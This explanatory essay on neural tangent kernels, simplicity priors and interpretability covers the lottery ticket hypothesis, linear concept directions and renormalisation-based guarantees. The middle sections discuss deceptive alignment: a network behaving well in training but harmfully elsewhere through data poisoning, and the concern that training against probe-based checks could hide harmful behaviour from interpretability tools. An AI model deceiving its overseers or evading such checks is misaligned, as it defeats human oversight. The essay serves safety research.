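Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that gives more weight to shorter programs, has both properties. If a program of K bits generates the data, its prior probability is at least about 2^(−K), so the method makes only a limited number of mistakes before that program dominates. This guarantee holds only if the prior makes simple functions probable.

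Chris Mingard and colleagues argued that training a network resembles drawing one at random from those that fit the data, and that random networks favour simple functions. Their mathematical result shows only that probable functions are simple, which would also be true of a learner that could represent only linear functions. One participant suspected that the NTK lacks the converse property, that simple functions are probable, but knew of no formal treatment.

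Many simple functions are very improbable under the NTK. For example, a product of three unknown coordinates out of 100 takes only about 17 bits to describe, because there are 161,700 possibilities. A learner that treated them all as equally likely could usually find the right one from about 20 noiseless examples. By the earlier counting argument, any fixed kernel given 1,000 examples captures at most 0.6% of such a function on average.

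Trained networks do not fully meet the standard either. Any parity on 100 coordinates can be described in only 100 bits, yet gradient training seems unable to learn the large ones. Feature learning increases the number of simple functions a network can learn, but it does not make the network a Solomonoff inductor.

In the comments on *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, its defenders asked why a theory of generalisation should have to explain feature learning. They argued that Solomonoff induction has no hidden layers, and that a prior would be useful without describing the neurons if it correctly predicted the network's behaviour. A critic replied that neurons which detect curves or dogs' noses probably help the network classify images, so an accurate prior would have to account for their effect. The defenders' position is reasonable for predicting outputs, but it isn't enough for interpretability,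 because two networks can compute the same function in different ways.

### Does training select a model or build one?

In 2018, Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large random network contains small subnetworks that could match the full network's accuracy if trained alone. Wentworth disagrees with some readers' interpretation that training finds a useful circuit that already exists. He objects that removing connections changes what the remaining circuit computes. With enough connections of different strengths, pruning could turn a network with nothing useful in it into any circuit of the same size.

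Wentworth suggests replacing the subnetworks with the functions in the network's tangent space, which are those the linearised model can represent. The random initial weights determine this set of functions, and training selects one of them if it stays close to the linearised model.

This matters for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing a different goal. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, Abram Demski (2021) considers an attacker who alters an ordinary training procedure so that the network behaves almost identically on the original examples but harmfully on certain others, as happens in data-poisoning attacks. If training only selects from circuits that already exist in the untrained network, the harmful circuit must have been there from the beginning, and ordinary training would not select against it.

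Demski devised this argument to make the lottery ticket hypothesis look absurd, but later became less sure that its conclusion was wrong. If the conclusion is right, it undermines safety plans that start with a harmless network and try to keep it harmless at every training step, because the random network may not be harmless even before training.

One reply was that harmless circuits might outnumber the deceptive one. Another was that the altered training might make a circuit deceptive rather than find one that already was. Demski accepted that this second reply would remove the concern under the original lottery ticket hypothesis, but thought it fitted the tangent-space version less well. In the comments on *Parsing Abram on Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), one person argued that if training picks at random among functions that score perfectly, and most of these are deceptive,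 we should expect deception. The response was that a rock also "contains" deceptive agents if we are free to interpret it as a mixture of computations.

Under the kernel equations, gradient flow on a linearised model reaches exactly one of the functions that fit the training data, the one whose weights are nearest to the initial weights. Counting deceptive and harmless functions is therefore little help in predicting the result. Training on different data generally leads to a different function. The tangent space may contain a harmful function that ordinary training would never reach, but this does not show that the function it does reach is safe on new inputs.

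The selection argument also requires the linear approximation to hold throughout training. It did not hold for the image classifiers that Chizat and colleagues linearised, as normal training gave much better results. The approximation is more plausible for fine-tuning, but there the tangent space depends on what the model learned in pre-training, including any harmful tendencies. Concerns about deception that arises during training do not depend on the kernel regime.

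### Nearly linear features

Interpretability researchers often make a different claim about linearity, that a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. In symbols, the vector of hidden activations is approximately

h(x) ≈ Σₖ zₖ(x)vₖ,

where vₖ is the direction for concept k and zₖ(x) is how strongly the concept is present in the input x. Beren Millidge (2023), in *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, argues that this holds well enough to be useful. Researchers could then detect a concept by measuring one direction and suppress it by removing that direction. A direction for truthfulness, for example, might serve as a lie detector.

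As evidence, Millidge cites the success of linear probes, the removal of concepts by erasing a few directions, image generators in which moving along one direction adds sunglasses to a face, and the merging of models by averaging their weights. In the discussion, Millidge put the representations at "90% linear" but called the number completely uncalibrated. Commenters pointed to work on concept erasure in which nonlinear methods could still recover a concept after an attempt to remove it.

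Linearity in the weights does not imply that a network represents concepts as directions, or vice versa. One commenter noted that a·sin(x) + b·cos(y) is linear in the weights a and b but not in the inputs x and y. An infinitely wide network in the kernel regime is linear in its weights but learns no concept directions, as Yang and Hu's Word2Vec experiment illustrated.

Millidge listed the NTK as one possible reason that features are nearly linear, but later agreed that the specifics of this explanation were bad. The case for linear probes and lie detectors therefore does not depend on the kernel regime. If anything, a fixed kernel would weaken that case, because the network would not learn a representation of truthfulness for them to find.

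Millidge's main concern is that researchers may notice only linear features because their tools are designed to find only those. Training a model to pass checks based on those tools could also push harmful behaviour into nonlinear representations that the tools cannot detect.

### Scale-aware interpretability

A guarantee about a model's behaviour has to cover whatever an explanation of the model leaves out. Sparse autoencoders, a common interpretability tool, describe each activation vector as a combination of a few directions, or features, from a large learned set. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) object that such tools can learn different features in different training runs and cannot bound the effect of what they miss.

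One proposal is to borrow from renormalisation, a set of methods in physics for replacing a detailed description of a system with a coarser one while tracking the effect of the discarded details. The aim is to guarantee that changes confined to the discarded part cannot alter a chosen behaviour by more than some amount ε, a property called separation of scales.

A fixed kernel is a natural place to start because its eigenvalues rank its eigenfunctions. Suppose we discard 10,000 eigenfunctions of a rotation-invariant kernel, each with an eigenvalue of 0.00001, and someone then changes the corresponding part of the coefficient vector β by a total length of 1. The root-mean-square change in the output is only √0.00001, or about 0.003. But at a single input chosen in advance, the changes can all add up, and the output can move by √(10,000 × 0.00001), or about 0.32. The effect on a rare input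 can therefore be a hundred times the average effect, so even in the kernel regime, small eigenvalues alone are not enough for a worst-case guarantee.

Greenspan and colleagues treat the kernel regime as one class of models, which learns no representations, and also draw on theories in which the kernel changes. Some of these theories suggest that a single network can be lazy in some directions and learn features in others. They also cite evidence that fixed-kernel models fall short of feature-learning networks as computation increases. A guarantee that assumed a fixed kernel would therefore not cover the models they care about.

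Training can change the ranking. In *Finding Features in Neural Networks with the Empirical NTK*, Jennifer Lin (2025) computed the tangent kernel of a network with 512 hidden neurons that learned to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 29. At initialisation, the kernel had 56 large eigenvalues followed by a sharp drop. The eigenvectors for those 56 eigenvalues corresponded to waves in a or b alone. A second group of 56 emerged around epoch 90, when the network began to generalise, and their eigenvectors corresponded to waves in a + b and a − b.

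Discarding everything below the first drop at initialisation would have removed the features that the network later used to solve the task. The trained kernel did reveal those features, which suggests that tangent kernels can help interpretability outside the kernel regime. Lin had tested the method only on toy models with known features and planned to try small transformers next.

Greenspan and colleagues propose a research agenda and do not yet have a guarantee for a large model. They want to start with a toy model whose hierarchy of features is known, then develop a general tool for real networks. They warn that a feature can look negligible at one scale but still decisively affect large-scale behaviour, and that guarantees proved in idealised cases may weaken in real ones.
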